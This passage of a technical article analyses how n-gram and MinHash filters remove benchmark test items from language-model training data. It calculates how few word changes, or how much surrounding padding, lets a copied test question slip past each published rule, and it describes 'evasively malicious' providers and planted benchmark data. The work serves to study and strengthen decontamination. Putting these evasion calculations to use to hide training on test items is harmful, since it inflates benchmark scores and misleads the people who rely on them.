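# Adversarial Robustness of Near-Duplicate Detection for Benchmark Decontamination

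## What decontamination is and what it means to evade it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to measure what a language model can do. The score, usually the share of questions the model answers correctly, is informative only if the model did not train on those questions. For most benchmarks this is not guaranteed, because the questions are public and developers train language models on text collected in bulk from the web. Contamination is the presence in training data of a benchmark's test items, or of equivalent text. Decontamination is the removal of such text, normally before training. Training data can run to trillions of words, too many to read by hand, so developers use automatic filters to discard documents that match test items too closely. These filters are good at catching plain copies but bad at catching altered ones. A filter is robust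 to the extent that it keeps working on altered text, whether the alteration was accidental or meant to evade the filter.

### How a test question gets into training data

GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems, includes a question about a woman named Janet whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for two dollars each. How much does she make per day? (Eighteen dollars.)

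The simplest way for GSM8K to enter a training set is for somebody to upload the file to a website, where a web crawler collects it. A student might post the question about Janet's ducks on a homework forum, where a stranger works through the arithmetic, so the page also contains the answer. A teacher might translate the question into Spanish. A developer who wants more practice problems might ask a language model to write some. If that model trained on the question, it may well produce a similar one about a farmer with 16 eggs, a breakfast and a market stall.

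The last route has real examples. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports one in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model. One problem in HumanEval, OpenAI's coding benchmark, is to sum the numbers from 1 to n. A CodeAlpaca exercise sets the same problem, with a different function name and a loop in place of HumanEval's one-line solution.

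Test items can also leak after pretraining. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) lists leaks during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) and after release, when people type benchmark questions into a deployed model and so expose them to its developer. The survey also distinguishes leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. A model trained on both can learn to output "18" without learning to subtract seven from 16.

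Contamination inflates a model's benchmark score, and it cannot be detected from the score alone. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both get 92 percent on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key. The problem is harder with language models because outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data.

### What decontamination is not

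Deduplication is the removal of repeated documents from training data, whether or not they relate to a benchmark. Developers do it largely because they believe it improves models. It compares training documents with one another, not with the test, so it leaves one copy of the question about Janet's ducks whether the question appeared once or five hundred times. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even after a developer deletes every original question, paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic exercises may remain and still lead to the right answer.

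Developers also report overlap after training a model. They identify the test items that appeared in the training data and publish a separate score for the rest, the "clean" subset. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, reviewed the publications of the time and found this practice much more common than removal. They objected that training on some items of a benchmark can raise scores on its other items, so the clean subset may not be clean. They also objected that outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, because developers publish neither the training data nor the list of items they set aside. In addition, if the filter misses a reworded item, that item goes into the clean subset and raises the score that the developer presents as trustworthy.

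Dekoninck and colleagues found only three works that described removing benchmark data before training. One of them, the paper on Google's PaLM model, described only a search for a canary string, a unique marker that benchmark authors place in their files so that developers can find and remove them. A forum post that quotes a single question does not carry the marker, so this search would miss it.

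Disclosure has improved since. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) collects the procedures that developers describe in their model reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3. All but one match strings of words or characters. The exception, the Gemini 2.5 report, mentions a check on meaning without naming a method.

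### What counts as a copy

Cheng and colleagues define contamination, at its simplest, as the training set and the test set sharing at least one element. Taken literally, this covers only identical items, but a filter has to deal with much more.

A verbatim copy has the same words in the same order, apart from formatting. A near-duplicate shares most but not all of the original's wording. For example, only the name Janet might be changed to Maria. A semantic duplicate has different wording, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Yang and colleagues found an example in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The test set asks, "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" The training set asks, "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" They have the same answer, but the longest run of words they share is "How many".

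Semantic duplicates can differ more than this. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues matched it to a training exercise on finding the largest sum of any contiguous stretch of a list of integers. The first problem is a case of the second if each 0 is counted as +1 and each 1 as −1.

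They found such pairs by searching the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for duplicates of MBPP and of Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. They then had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs by form. The table orders the forms roughly from closest to most distant.

| Form of duplicate | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word-for-word restatement | 15.3% | 2.2% |
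| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The shares are only as reliable as the model that did the sorting, but the last row is the largest for both benchmarks by a wide margin. It is also the most contestable, because a different problem with the same algorithm may not count as contamination. Angulo and colleagues' criterion is whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure to paraphrases and translations of test items, so they count both as direct contamination, however badly filters handle them. It would not have prevented exposure to an exercise that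 somebody wrote without ever seeing the benchmark. They therefore put the kind of overlap that Spiesberger and colleagues study in a separate class, where training data over-represents a pattern but no particular item has leaked. Yang and colleagues found a similar case in GSM8K, where a training question and a test question differ in little more than names and numbers, and left open whether it counts as contamination.

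The secrecy rule is better for deciding who is at fault, but the definition based on what a model can learn is better for judging a filter, because a text's effect on the score does not depend on how the text came to be written.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter can let a contaminated text through, which is a false negative, or remove a harmless one, which is a false positive. Yang and colleagues give an example of a false positive from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Two group theory questions each present a pair of statements and offer the same four options, such as "True, True" and "False, False". The statements differ, so the problems are different, but a filter that looks for shared word sequences flags the pair because the options match word for word.

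Most filters compute some similarity s(x, t) between a training text x and a test item t, and remove x if s(x, t) reaches a threshold τ for any t. Lowering τ makes the filter stricter. This can only add to the set of removed texts, so false negatives can only fall and false positives can only rise. Raising τ does the reverse. A developer who wants fewer errors of both kinds therefore needs a better measure of similarity.

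Because contamination is rare, lowering the threshold can remove far more harmless documents than contaminated ones. Suppose that 100 documents in a million are contaminated, and that a lower threshold catches ten more of them while raising the rate of false alarms from 0.1 to 1 percent. To remove those ten, the developer loses about 9,000 more harmless documents. The lost documents are the ones that most resemble test questions, which for a mathematics benchmark means mathematics exercises, the material that a developer would most like to keep.

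### Who lets the text through

Dekoninck and colleagues sort model providers into four types by what they do about contamination:

- A *proactive* provider takes sufficient measures to keep test items out, so that the score represents what the model can do.
- An *honest-but-negligent* provider does not put test items in, but does too little to keep them out.
- An *openly malicious* provider deliberately trains on benchmark data to raise the score and makes no effort to hide it.
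- An *evasively malicious* provider does the same, but alters the data or the training procedure so that checks will not detect it.

This classification depends heavily on what counts as "sufficient". Every filter has false negatives, so a developer who runs one in good faith may still train on test items. Dekoninck and colleagues concede that the line between types "can be blurry" and place reasonable but incomplete measures somewhere between proactive and negligent. The team behind Olmo 3, for example, filtered its data, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found verbatim copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the team reported results. (The team has since fixed the error.) They could find the copies only because the team publishes its data, so a less open developer with the same problem would appear less contaminated.

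Dekoninck and colleagues judged most providers of early 2024 to be honest but negligent, because their publications described no active decontamination. Such an omission is weak evidence of negligence, but outsiders often have little other evidence. Angulo and colleagues had two coders read system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, and judge each by the first capability score it reported. Of 38 documents, 5 percent fully stated how the evaluators had dealt with direct contamination, and only 21 percent mentioned it at all. The coders agreed on this point only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain.

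The four types also omit the outside party, who can plant text in data that others collect. In that case the intent is the outsider's, and the developer may be honest. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a party, who supplies a benchmark or a training dataset that developers adopt because it raises their scores.

A contaminated text evades decontamination when it passes the check, even if nobody intended it to. Honest developers paraphrase their fine-tuning data, or translate it into another language and back, to add variety. They also buy or borrow synthetic data from models that may themselves be contaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues think the contamination they found in Olmo 3's data is probably accidental. An accidental paraphrase passes or fails by luck, whereas a person who knows which filter a developer uses can choose text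 that passes. The filter will therefore probably miss more when someone is trying to evade it, so the share of accidental duplicates it misses is better read as a lower bound.

### What counts as a successful evasion

An evasion matters only if the text passes the check and training on it still raises the score. A page of random letters passes every filter, but training on it doesn't help a model answer the benchmark's questions. Dekoninck and colleagues include both conditions in their account of what a malicious provider needs. Cheng and colleagues report that some researchers count an overlap as contamination only if it improves performance. That makes contamination very hard to establish, since one would have to train a model to find out. It is simpler to define contamination as the presence of the text in the training data and to require a higher score only for evasion.

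The two conditions conflict because the more a text departs from the test item, the more likely it is to pass the filter and the less it may teach the model. Heavier rewriting cut the score gain by roughly half in Dekoninck and colleagues' experiments on Phi-2, a small model from 2023. Later results vary by task. With Olmo 3, Spiesberger and colleagues found that rewritten murder mysteries raised scores about as much as exact copies did, while logic puzzles with shuffled clues, substituted categories and new wording lowered them. Those puzzles kept the logic of the originals, but they would fail as an evasion even if every filter let them through. A study of evasion therefore needs to measure both how often altered text escapes detection and how much it raises scores.

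It also matters what the check examines. A check on the data compares training text with test items. It can run before training, and the developer can delete what it finds, but it requires the training data, which developers seldom release. Dekoninck and colleagues call this oracle access. A check on the finished model works from the model's answers, its probabilities or its internal weights, and looks for signs that it trained on the test. Outsiders can run some of these checks, though only after training, when there is nothing left to filter. (The vocabulary is not settled: Cheng and colleagues use "white-box" for methods that need the training data as well as for those that need the model's internals.)

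Who has reason to evade a check depends on whether it examines the training data or the finished model. A malicious provider doesn't need to evade its own data filter, because it can turn the filter off. Evading a data check is useful only when someone else runs it: an auditor with access, researchers studying a public dataset, or an honest developer filtering text that an outsider planted. A provider that keeps its data private faces only checks on the finished model. Angulo and colleagues argue that the truthful entry under direct contamination for such models is often "unknown".

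## Matching exact word sequences

The most common way to find test questions in training data is to look for runs of words that appear in both. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs" is a 5-gram, and so is "ducks lay 16 eggs per", which overlaps it. A text of m words contains m − n + 1 n-grams. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, credit OpenAI's GPT-3 models with making n-gram checks standard practice in pretraining. Most filters published since then are variations on one procedure.

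### The procedure

Filters first normalise the benchmark and the training text, putting both in a standard form so that trivial differences do not prevent a match. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open pretraining dataset, lists four steps: convert variant Unicode characters to a common form, lowercase the text, split it into tokens, and drop common English words. Tokens, the units a filter counts, are whole words in some filters and the word fragments that language models use in others, so a "13-gram" varies in length between filters.

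The developer then collects every n-gram in the benchmarks into an index, usually storing each as a hash, a short number computed from the text. Benchmarks are much smaller than training data, so the index takes little memory, and it can be reused across many runs. The filter scans the training text and looks up its n-grams in the index.

Developers disagree about what the index should contain. Many benchmarks include a training split, a set of practice questions that anyone may train on. The MixtureVitae team deleted from its index every 13-gram that also occurs in the training split. This keeps the practice questions from being flagged as matches, but it also removes from the index any wording that test questions share with them. The Olmo 3 team instead removed matches with every split, because it also used the training questions of some benchmarks as test questions (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

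Looking up every n-gram in trillions of words is slow, so Olmo 3's tool, decon, checks n-grams only at regular intervals. When it finds a match, it extends the match in both directions to measure the full overlap. Checking at intervals can miss short matches. If a filter checks one n-gram every s tokens, a shared run is certain to contain a checked n-gram only if the run is at least n + s − 1 tokens long. The n-grams that decon checks do not overlap, so s is at least n, and the run must be at least 2n − 1 tokens long. That is nine tokens for 5-grams and 25 for 13-grams. Whether decon finds a shorter run depends on where the run falls in the document.

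Finally, the developer applies a rule to decide whether the matches amount to contamination, and removes the text if they do. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes removing the whole document, and Idahl and colleagues' pipeline does the same. Removing only the matched words would save the rest of a long page, but it could leave behind the answer or the unmatched part of the question.

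### Formatting differences that survive normalisation

Normalisation removes only the differences its designer thought of. Lower-casing makes "Janet" and "JANET" the same, and the Unicode step turns the single character ² into an ordinary 2. Neither step turns "sixteen" into "16", "two dollars" into "$2", or the typesetting code \frac{1}{2} into 1/2. Mathematical text is affected most, because a formula may occur every few words. If each formula is typed differently, the runs of text between them are too short to match. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives formatting as a reason why some evaluation documents, including questions from the AIME mathematics competition, got through the company's filters.

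A filter that drops common words such as "the" and "a" still matches a passage when someone swaps one for the other. But 13 of the remaining words may span 20 or more words of the original, so a document must contain a longer copied passage to match, and some short questions are left with fewer than 13 words.

The layout of a test item can also prevent a match. The first version of decon failed on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, because of a preprocessing fault. It also mishandled DROP, whose items consist of a short question about a long passage. The Olmo 3 team fixed this by scoring the question, answer and passage separately. The score depends mainly on the question, with the other two as support when the question is short or edited. The team also often found datasets that contained a benchmark's exact fields with different template text between them. Separate scoring helps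 here because an n-gram spanning the end of the question and the start of the answer would not match such a copy.

A translated text shares almost no exact word sequences with its original. Idahl and colleagues built their corpus by translating English web pages into 36 languages, so they checked the English originals for contamination instead. They did this only for a controlled experiment, and the corpus they released is not decontaminated.

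### The published rules

The simplest rules flag a document for a single match. Yang and colleagues describe GPT-3's rule as one shared 13-gram and GPT-4's as a shared run of 50 characters. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute to Llama 2 a rule of one shared 8-gram, the strictest they knew of. (OpenAI and Meta used the GPT-4 and Llama 2 checks to report overlap, not to remove it.)

Since then, developers have adopted more rules without settling on a standard. In their survey of nine model releases, Spiesberger and colleagues list 13-grams for Qwen and Qwen 2.5-Math, 10-grams for DeepSeek-R1, 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5, n-grams of unstated length for Gemini 2.5, and only exact matching for Llama 3. They list 13-grams for Olmo 3, but *K2-Horizon*, whose team reused Olmo 3's tool, decon, gives its default as 5. The K2-Horizon team raised this to 8 to require longer overlaps. It also gave rare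 n-grams more weight than common ones and required short items to match more closely than long ones.

Anthropic combined two text-matching rules with a search for canary strings. For multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, it removed documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs, so a page with four or fewer passes this check. For longer items, it removed documents with more than 40 percent overlap in 20-grams.

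Idahl and colleagues used NeMo Curator, a data-processing tool, to index n-grams of 8 to 13 tokens. A match counted only if the n-gram occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus, since a phrase found on hundreds of pages is probably a stock phrase. But as they describe the rule, it would also miss a widely quoted test question. If 50 web pages quote the same question, each of its n-grams occurs at least 50 times, so none of them counts as a match.

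Other rules measure how much of the test item appears in the training text. *Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic training data, describes a toolkit from the Allen Institute for AI that finds shared 5-grams and computes the share of the test item's tokens that they cover. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses containment, the number of shared 8- and 13-grams divided by the number in the benchmark question. If containment reaches 0.5, a language model judges the pair.

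| Rule | What triggers it | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | One shared 13-gram | Nothing |
| GPT-4 | One shared run of 50 characters | Nothing |
| Llama 2, as attributed | One shared 8-gram | Nothing |
| NeMo Curator | One shared n-gram of 8 to 13 tokens, if rare in the corpus | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, multiple choice | Five exact question-answer pairs | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, longer items | Over 40% overlap in 20-grams | Not stated |
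| decon, as *K2-Horizon* used it | Weighted score of 0.85 | The test item |
| Toolkit in *Optimsyn* | Over 30% of tokens in shared 5-grams | The test item |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Half of the n-grams shared (leads to a judge) | The test item |

### False alarms

Not everyone uses the strictest rule, a single shared 8-gram, because unrelated texts share 8-grams too. Yang and colleagues' two group theory questions, from the previous section, have the same four answer options. These options form a run of 12 tokens, counting the letters A to D. The run contains five 8-grams and three 10-grams, so a single-match rule at either length flags the pair. A 13-gram rule doesn't, because the run is one token too short.

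To test detection methods, Yang and colleagues built sets of question pairs from three MMLU subjects, half of them matched and half random. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that match with the share of matching pairs that are flagged, and runs from 0 for a method that finds no matches to 1 for a perfect one. When the matched pairs were exact copies, a 10-gram filter scored 1 in sociology, 0.926 in abstract algebra and 0.816 in US history. If the filter caught all 100 copies in each subject, as a filter for exact matches should, it must also have flagged 16 of the 100 random pairs in algebra and 45 in US history. The likely cause is stock wording that recurs across a subject's questions.

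Developers have several ways to reduce such errors. The MixtureVitae team strips out boilerplate and exam instructions before building the index. The Olmo 3 team matches the full text of an answer, not just its letter. Very short test items remain a problem because their few words appear in many unrelated documents. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which planted test questions in a corpus at known rates, dropped short texts that were likely to produce many spurious matches when cleaning the corpus. The researchers could do this because they chose what to plant, but a developer cannot drop short questions from someone else's benchmark.

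Filters tuned on English can also wrongly flag text in other languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a multilingual open model, states that matching against benchmarks removed 17.41 percent of one multilingual dataset, and attributes most of the removals to false positives.

Longer n-grams, minimum shares and exemptions for common phrases reduce false alarms, but they also make real copies easier to miss.

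### How many words have to change

Suppose a test item has m words and the filter flags any shared n-gram. Changing one word breaks every n-gram that contains it, which is at most n of them. Dividing the text into consecutive blocks of n words and changing the last word of each full block leaves no unchanged run longer than n − 1 words, so no original n-gram survives. This takes m/n changes, rounded down. This is the minimum, because the full blocks do not overlap and each is an n-gram that needs its own change.

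The question about Janet's ducks is 52 words long, and changing four of them, or one in thirteen, is enough to remove all of its 13-grams. A 20-gram rule takes two changes to evade, a 10-gram rule five, an 8-gram rule six and a 5-gram rule ten. Halving n roughly doubles the number of changes needed, but the number stays low at any length that a developer could use without getting too many false alarms.

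The changes don't have to be placed carefully. If someone rewording the question changes each word independently with a probability of 30 percent, a particular run of 13 words stays intact with probability 0.7 to the power of 13, or about 1 percent. Such a run could begin in 40 places, but because these runs overlap heavily, the chance that at least one stays intact is at most about 12 percent. Real paraphrases do not change words independently, but the calculation shows why an ordinary rewording will often pass a 13-gram filter by accident.

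Yang and colleagues' rewording of the question changes far more than four words. In the opening sentences alone, "lay" becomes "produce", "eats" becomes "consumes" and "breakfast" becomes "morning meal". The longest word sequences the two versions share are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", at four words each. No rule in the table would flag a match that short. GPT-4's 50-character rule would also miss it, because the longest shared run is 25 characters, counting spaces. A 4-gram filter would catch the rewording, but it would also flag any page containing the phrase "at the farmers' market".

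The formula gives zero for short items. The MATH question from the previous section, "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", has nine words, so it contains no 10-gram or 13-gram. A filter using either length misses even an exact copy unless the match extends into the answer. An 8-gram rule or the 50-character rule would catch the copy.

Rules that require a minimum share of matching n-grams take even fewer changes to evade, because some n-grams can survive. A 500-token item, for example, has 481 20-grams. If the filter flags a document containing more than 40 percent of them, 192 can remain and 289 must be removed. Changing one token removes up to 20, so 15 changes are enough, compared with 25 if a single surviving 20-gram would flag the document. A developer who adopts the 40 percent threshold to avoid false alarms will therefore miss a copy that keeps 97 percent of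 the original tokens.

A rule's sensitivity to edits also depends on whether it counts shared n-grams or the tokens they cover. Changing one word in the middle of the 52-word question about the ducks leaves 27 of its 40 13-grams intact, or 68 percent. But the text on either side is long enough to match, so the other 51 words still lie within a shared 13-gram, and the overlap measured by covered tokens is 98 percent. Token coverage, the measure that *Optimsyn* describes, is therefore less sensitive to isolated edits. By this measure, with 5-grams and a threshold of 30 percent, the question needs eight changes to fall below the threshold, nearly as many as the ten needed to remove every 5-gram.

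### Padding and the denominator

Padding surrounds a test item with unrelated text without changing the item. It also happens unintentionally, in forum threads and other long web pages that quote a single question. Whether padding helps a document pass depends on what the rule divides the amount of matching text by.

Let S be the number of the item's n-grams that appear in the document, T the number in the item, and D the number in the document. A single-match rule flags the document if S is at least 1. A containment rule compares S/T with a threshold. Padding the document changes neither S nor T, so it can't evade either rule. It can evade a rule that compares S/D with a threshold, because every added word increases D and so lowers S/D.

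Suppose that a page reproduces the question about Janet's ducks exactly, and that the filter uses 20-grams. The item has 33 of them. On a page with nothing else, S/D is 100 percent. With 50 words of other text around the question, D rises to 83, and S/D falls just below 40 percent. On a page of 2,000 words it is 1.7 percent. Containment is 100 percent in all three cases. (Jaccard similarity, which the MinHash method estimates, also falls as a document grows.)

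Padding a document with extra text does not defeat most of the published rules. The GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 2 and NeMo Curator rules need only a single match. The rules in *Optimsyn* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* measure overlap as a fraction of the test item. The decon score apparently does the same, since *K2-Horizon* explains that a document copying only the question scores lower than one copying the whole item. Anthropic's five-pair rule uses a simple count, which surrounding text does not lower.

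For longer items, Anthropic states that it dropped documents with "more than a 40% 20-gram overlap with any evaluation", which can be read in at least two ways. It may mean that the document contained more than 40 percent of the evaluation's 20-grams, which fits the reason given for the rule, that a training document rarely contains the whole of a long evaluation. It may instead mean that more than 40 percent of the document's own 20-grams came from the evaluation, which fits the stated aim of finding documents that closely resemble it. Padding has no effect under the first reading, but under the second, a long page could quote a test item word for word and still pass the filter.

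"Evaluation" is also ambiguous. If it means a whole benchmark rather than a single item, then on the first reading the rule would apply only once a document reproduced two-fifths of the benchmark. One more phrase in the system card would resolve both ambiguities, and developers who publish an overlap threshold should say what they divided by.

A long document contains more n-grams than a short one, so it is more likely to share one with some test item by accident. A single-match rule therefore removes long documents more often, and a developer who removes whole documents can lose an entire book over one stray phrase. Dividing by the document's length, D, prevents this, but it fails on long pages, where a quoted question is hardest to notice. Containment usually avoids removing documents over a stray phrase, because the phrase is only a small part of a test item unless the item is very short.

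### Detection rates for reworded items

Two experiments measured how n-gram filters perform on deliberately reworded test questions. Yang and colleagues took MMLU questions from three subjects and had a language model rephrase them in English and also translate them into Chinese. Their 10-gram filter scored an F1 of 0 on both versions in every subject. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the filter scored 1 on exact copies of the problems but 0 after the model rewrote the solutions in Python or translated them into C or JavaScript.

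The zeros slightly overstate the n-gram filter's weakness. Yang and colleagues' procedure ran each rephrased version through a detector and tried again if the detector flagged it. If that detector was the n-gram filter, the surviving versions were bound to pass. Their result shows that a rewording that passes is easy to find, but not how often one passes on the first attempt.

Dekoninck and colleagues come closer to measuring that. They had GPT-4 heavily rewrite test questions from four benchmarks, and applied the single 8-gram rule before discarding anything. The rule flagged 0.7 percent of the rewritten questions from GSM8K and from MMLU, and 0.1 percent of those from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, two question-answering benchmarks. Lighter rewriting would leave more 8-grams intact.

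The two experiments are from 2023 and early 2024, but newer filters have not solved the problem. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published rules to naturally occurring duplicates in 2026, no single rule removed more than 6.5 percent of them. The K2-Horizon team, which ran its adapted version of decon against 208 benchmarks, states that the tool will not find a test item that someone has paraphrased or translated.

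## MinHash and document-level near-duplicate detection

MinHash estimates how much wording two whole documents share, whereas most of the rules in the previous section depend on whether particular word sequences survive in a training text. It replaces each document with a short fingerprint, so the comparison takes little computation even for very large collections. *SEDD* (2025), a paper on running the method on graphics processors, calls it the "de facto standard" for deduplicating language-model training data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher and Pythia among the models whose developers used it or something similar.

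Some developers also use MinHash for decontamination. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) reports that RETRO's developers removed every training document whose estimated similarity to a test document was 0.8 or more. RETRO is a model that looks up passages in a large database. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) used a threshold of 0.7 to keep test claims out of the training data for a fact-checking model.

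### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

MinHash comes from Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997). It first turns each document into a set of shingles, which are n-grams of words or characters. The set includes each shingle only once, however often it occurs in the document.

The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

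J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Containment has the same numerator, but the denominator is the size of A alone. One of Broder's examples shows the difference. Take the sentences "a rose is a rose is a rose" and "a rose is a flower which is a rose", and cut both into three-word shingles. The first has only three distinct shingles: "a rose is", "rose is a" and "is a rose". The second has those three and four others. The Jaccard similarity is therefore 3/7, or 0.43, while the containment of the first sentence in the second is 1. (The second sentence does not quote the first. It merely has all the same shingles, so even full containment doesn't prove that a document includes a passage.)

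### Why the smallest hash estimates the similarity

A hash function assigns each shingle a number that behaves as if drawn at random. Suppose a program applies one hash function to every shingle in both sentences and keeps only the smallest number from each sentence. Each of the seven distinct shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two minimums match if that shingle is one of the three the sentences share, and differ if it is one of the four that appear only in the second sentence. The chance that they match is therefore 3/7, which is the Jaccard similarity. The same argument works for any two sets.

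A single hash function shows only whether two documents' minimums match, so the program uses k of them and stores the k minimums as each document's signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the documents' similarity s. This estimate is correct on average, and its standard error is √(s(1 − s)/k), or 0.04 for s = 0.8 and k = 100. Halving the error takes four times as many hash functions. Broder thought that 100 samples were reasonable for practical purposes and 200 more than enough.

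MinHash signatures take up much less space than the sets of shingles they represent. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of the textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*, gives the example of a 50,000-byte document whose shingles take up 200,000 bytes after hashing. A 1,000-byte signature can replace them, and comparing two such signatures usually estimates the similarity of the documents to within a few percent.

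### Finding candidate pairs

Comparing every pair of documents is too slow even with short signatures. A million documents form half a trillion pairs, which would take almost six days to compare at a microsecond each, according to the same chapter. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons. It divides each signature into b bands of r hashes and, for each band, groups the documents whose values are identical throughout that band. Two documents become a candidate pair if they share a group for at least one band.

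The probability of this follows in three steps. Two documents with similarity s agree on all r hashes of a given band with probability s^r. They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r, and they differ somewhere in every band with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that they become a candidate pair is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of five hashes each, two documents with similarity s = 0.8 match in a given band with probability 0.328. The probability that they match in none of the 20 bands is 0.00035, so detection is nearly certain. At s = 0.1, a given band matches with probability 0.00001, and the chance that at least one of the 20 matches is about 0.0002. The probability of detection rises steeply between these points and passes one half at a similarity slightly above 0.5.

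Most pipelines then check each candidate pair and keep only those whose similarity reaches a threshold, often 0.8. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021) used five-word shingles and 9,000 hashes, in 450 bands of 20. (Their formula swaps b and r.) They computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and, if it was above 0.8, also required an edit similarity above 0.8. To calculate edit similarity, they divided the minimum number of single-token edits that turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from 1.

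The multilingual pipeline *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses five-character shingles and only 112 hashes, in 14 bands of eight, again with a threshold of 0.8. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), on a model for the energy industry, describes 20 bands of 13 hashes and the same threshold. The table applies the formula to these settings.

| Setting | Bands × hashes | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.67 | s = 0.8 |
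|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example in *Finding Similar Items* | 20 × 5 | 0.02% | 47% | 94% | 99.96% |
| Lee and colleagues | 450 × 20 | Under 0.0001% | 0.04% | 13% | 99.5% |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 14 × 8 | Under 0.0001% | 5% | 43% | 92% |
| *Towards EnergyGPT* | 20 × 13 | Under 0.0001% | 0.2% | 10% | 68% |

Three of these pipelines have the same nominal threshold but differ in how often they find pairs that just reach it. With 20 bands of 13 hashes, almost a third of such pairs never become candidates. The EnergyGPT team also compared the documents in each group with only a random tenth of that group, which loses more pairs. Missed pairs matter more in decontamination, where the leftover copy may be a test question, than in deduplication, where a few leftover copies among millions do little harm.

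### Padding

A 54-word question has 50 five-word shingles. Suppose a web page with 500 distinct shingles quotes it word for word. The two sets share 50 shingles out of 500, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.1, although the containment of the question in the page is 1. With 20 bands of five, the page has about a one in 5,000 chance of becoming a candidate, and if it does, the check against the threshold rejects it.

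When one set contains another, their Jaccard similarity is the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. The page could reach 0.8 only if it had at most 62 shingles, which allows 12 words besides the question. A forum post that adds the 13-word opening "Hi everyone, my daughter has this for homework and we are completely stuck" would therefore score below 0.8.

This follows from the definition of Jaccard similarity, not from an experiment, so it applies to any implementation that compares whole documents. Using more hashes does not help, because they only make the estimate of the 0.1 similarity more precise. Lee and colleagues' second test has the same weakness. A 504-word page that includes the question differs from the question alone by 450 insertions, so the edit similarity is 0.11. A developer could lower the threshold to 0.1, but then pages that share only a menu and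 a copyright notice might match.

### Rewording

Changing one word in the middle of the 54-word question replaces five of its 50 shingles. The two versions then share 45 shingles out of 55, a similarity of 0.82. A second change, far enough away that no shingle includes both words, leaves 40 out of 60, or 0.67. That is below both the usual threshold of 0.8 and the 0.7 that Roy Dipta and colleagues used. By comparison, removing every 13-gram from the same question takes four changes.

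The similarity falls quickly because each broken shingle removes one from the shared set and adds one to the union. For a text of N distinct shingles of w words each and k isolated changes, the similarity is (N − wk)/(N + wk), which is at least 0.8 only if wk is at most N/9. With five-word shingles, that allows at most one changed word for every 45 shingles. Longer shingles allow fewer changes. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes an earlier pipeline that used lowercase 13-grams and a threshold of 0.8. If those are runs of words, it allows at most one changed word for every 117 shingles.

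In a short question, changing one word can remove all shingle overlap with the original. The nine-word MATH question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" has five shingles of five words, and all of them contain "integers". Replacing that word with "numbers" reduces the similarity to 0.

The character shingles in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* are less sensitive to word swaps, though they don't help against padding. If the 54-word question is 300 characters long, it has up to 296 five-character shingles, and swapping one five-letter word for another changes nine of them. Three isolated swaps leave a similarity of about 0.83, and a fourth takes it below 0.8. Character shingles also suit languages written without spaces between words. But *Finding Similar Items* recommends five characters for texts the length of an email and nine for long documents such as research articles,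 because a long document contains so many common short strings that it overlaps with unrelated documents.

### What MinHash was built to find

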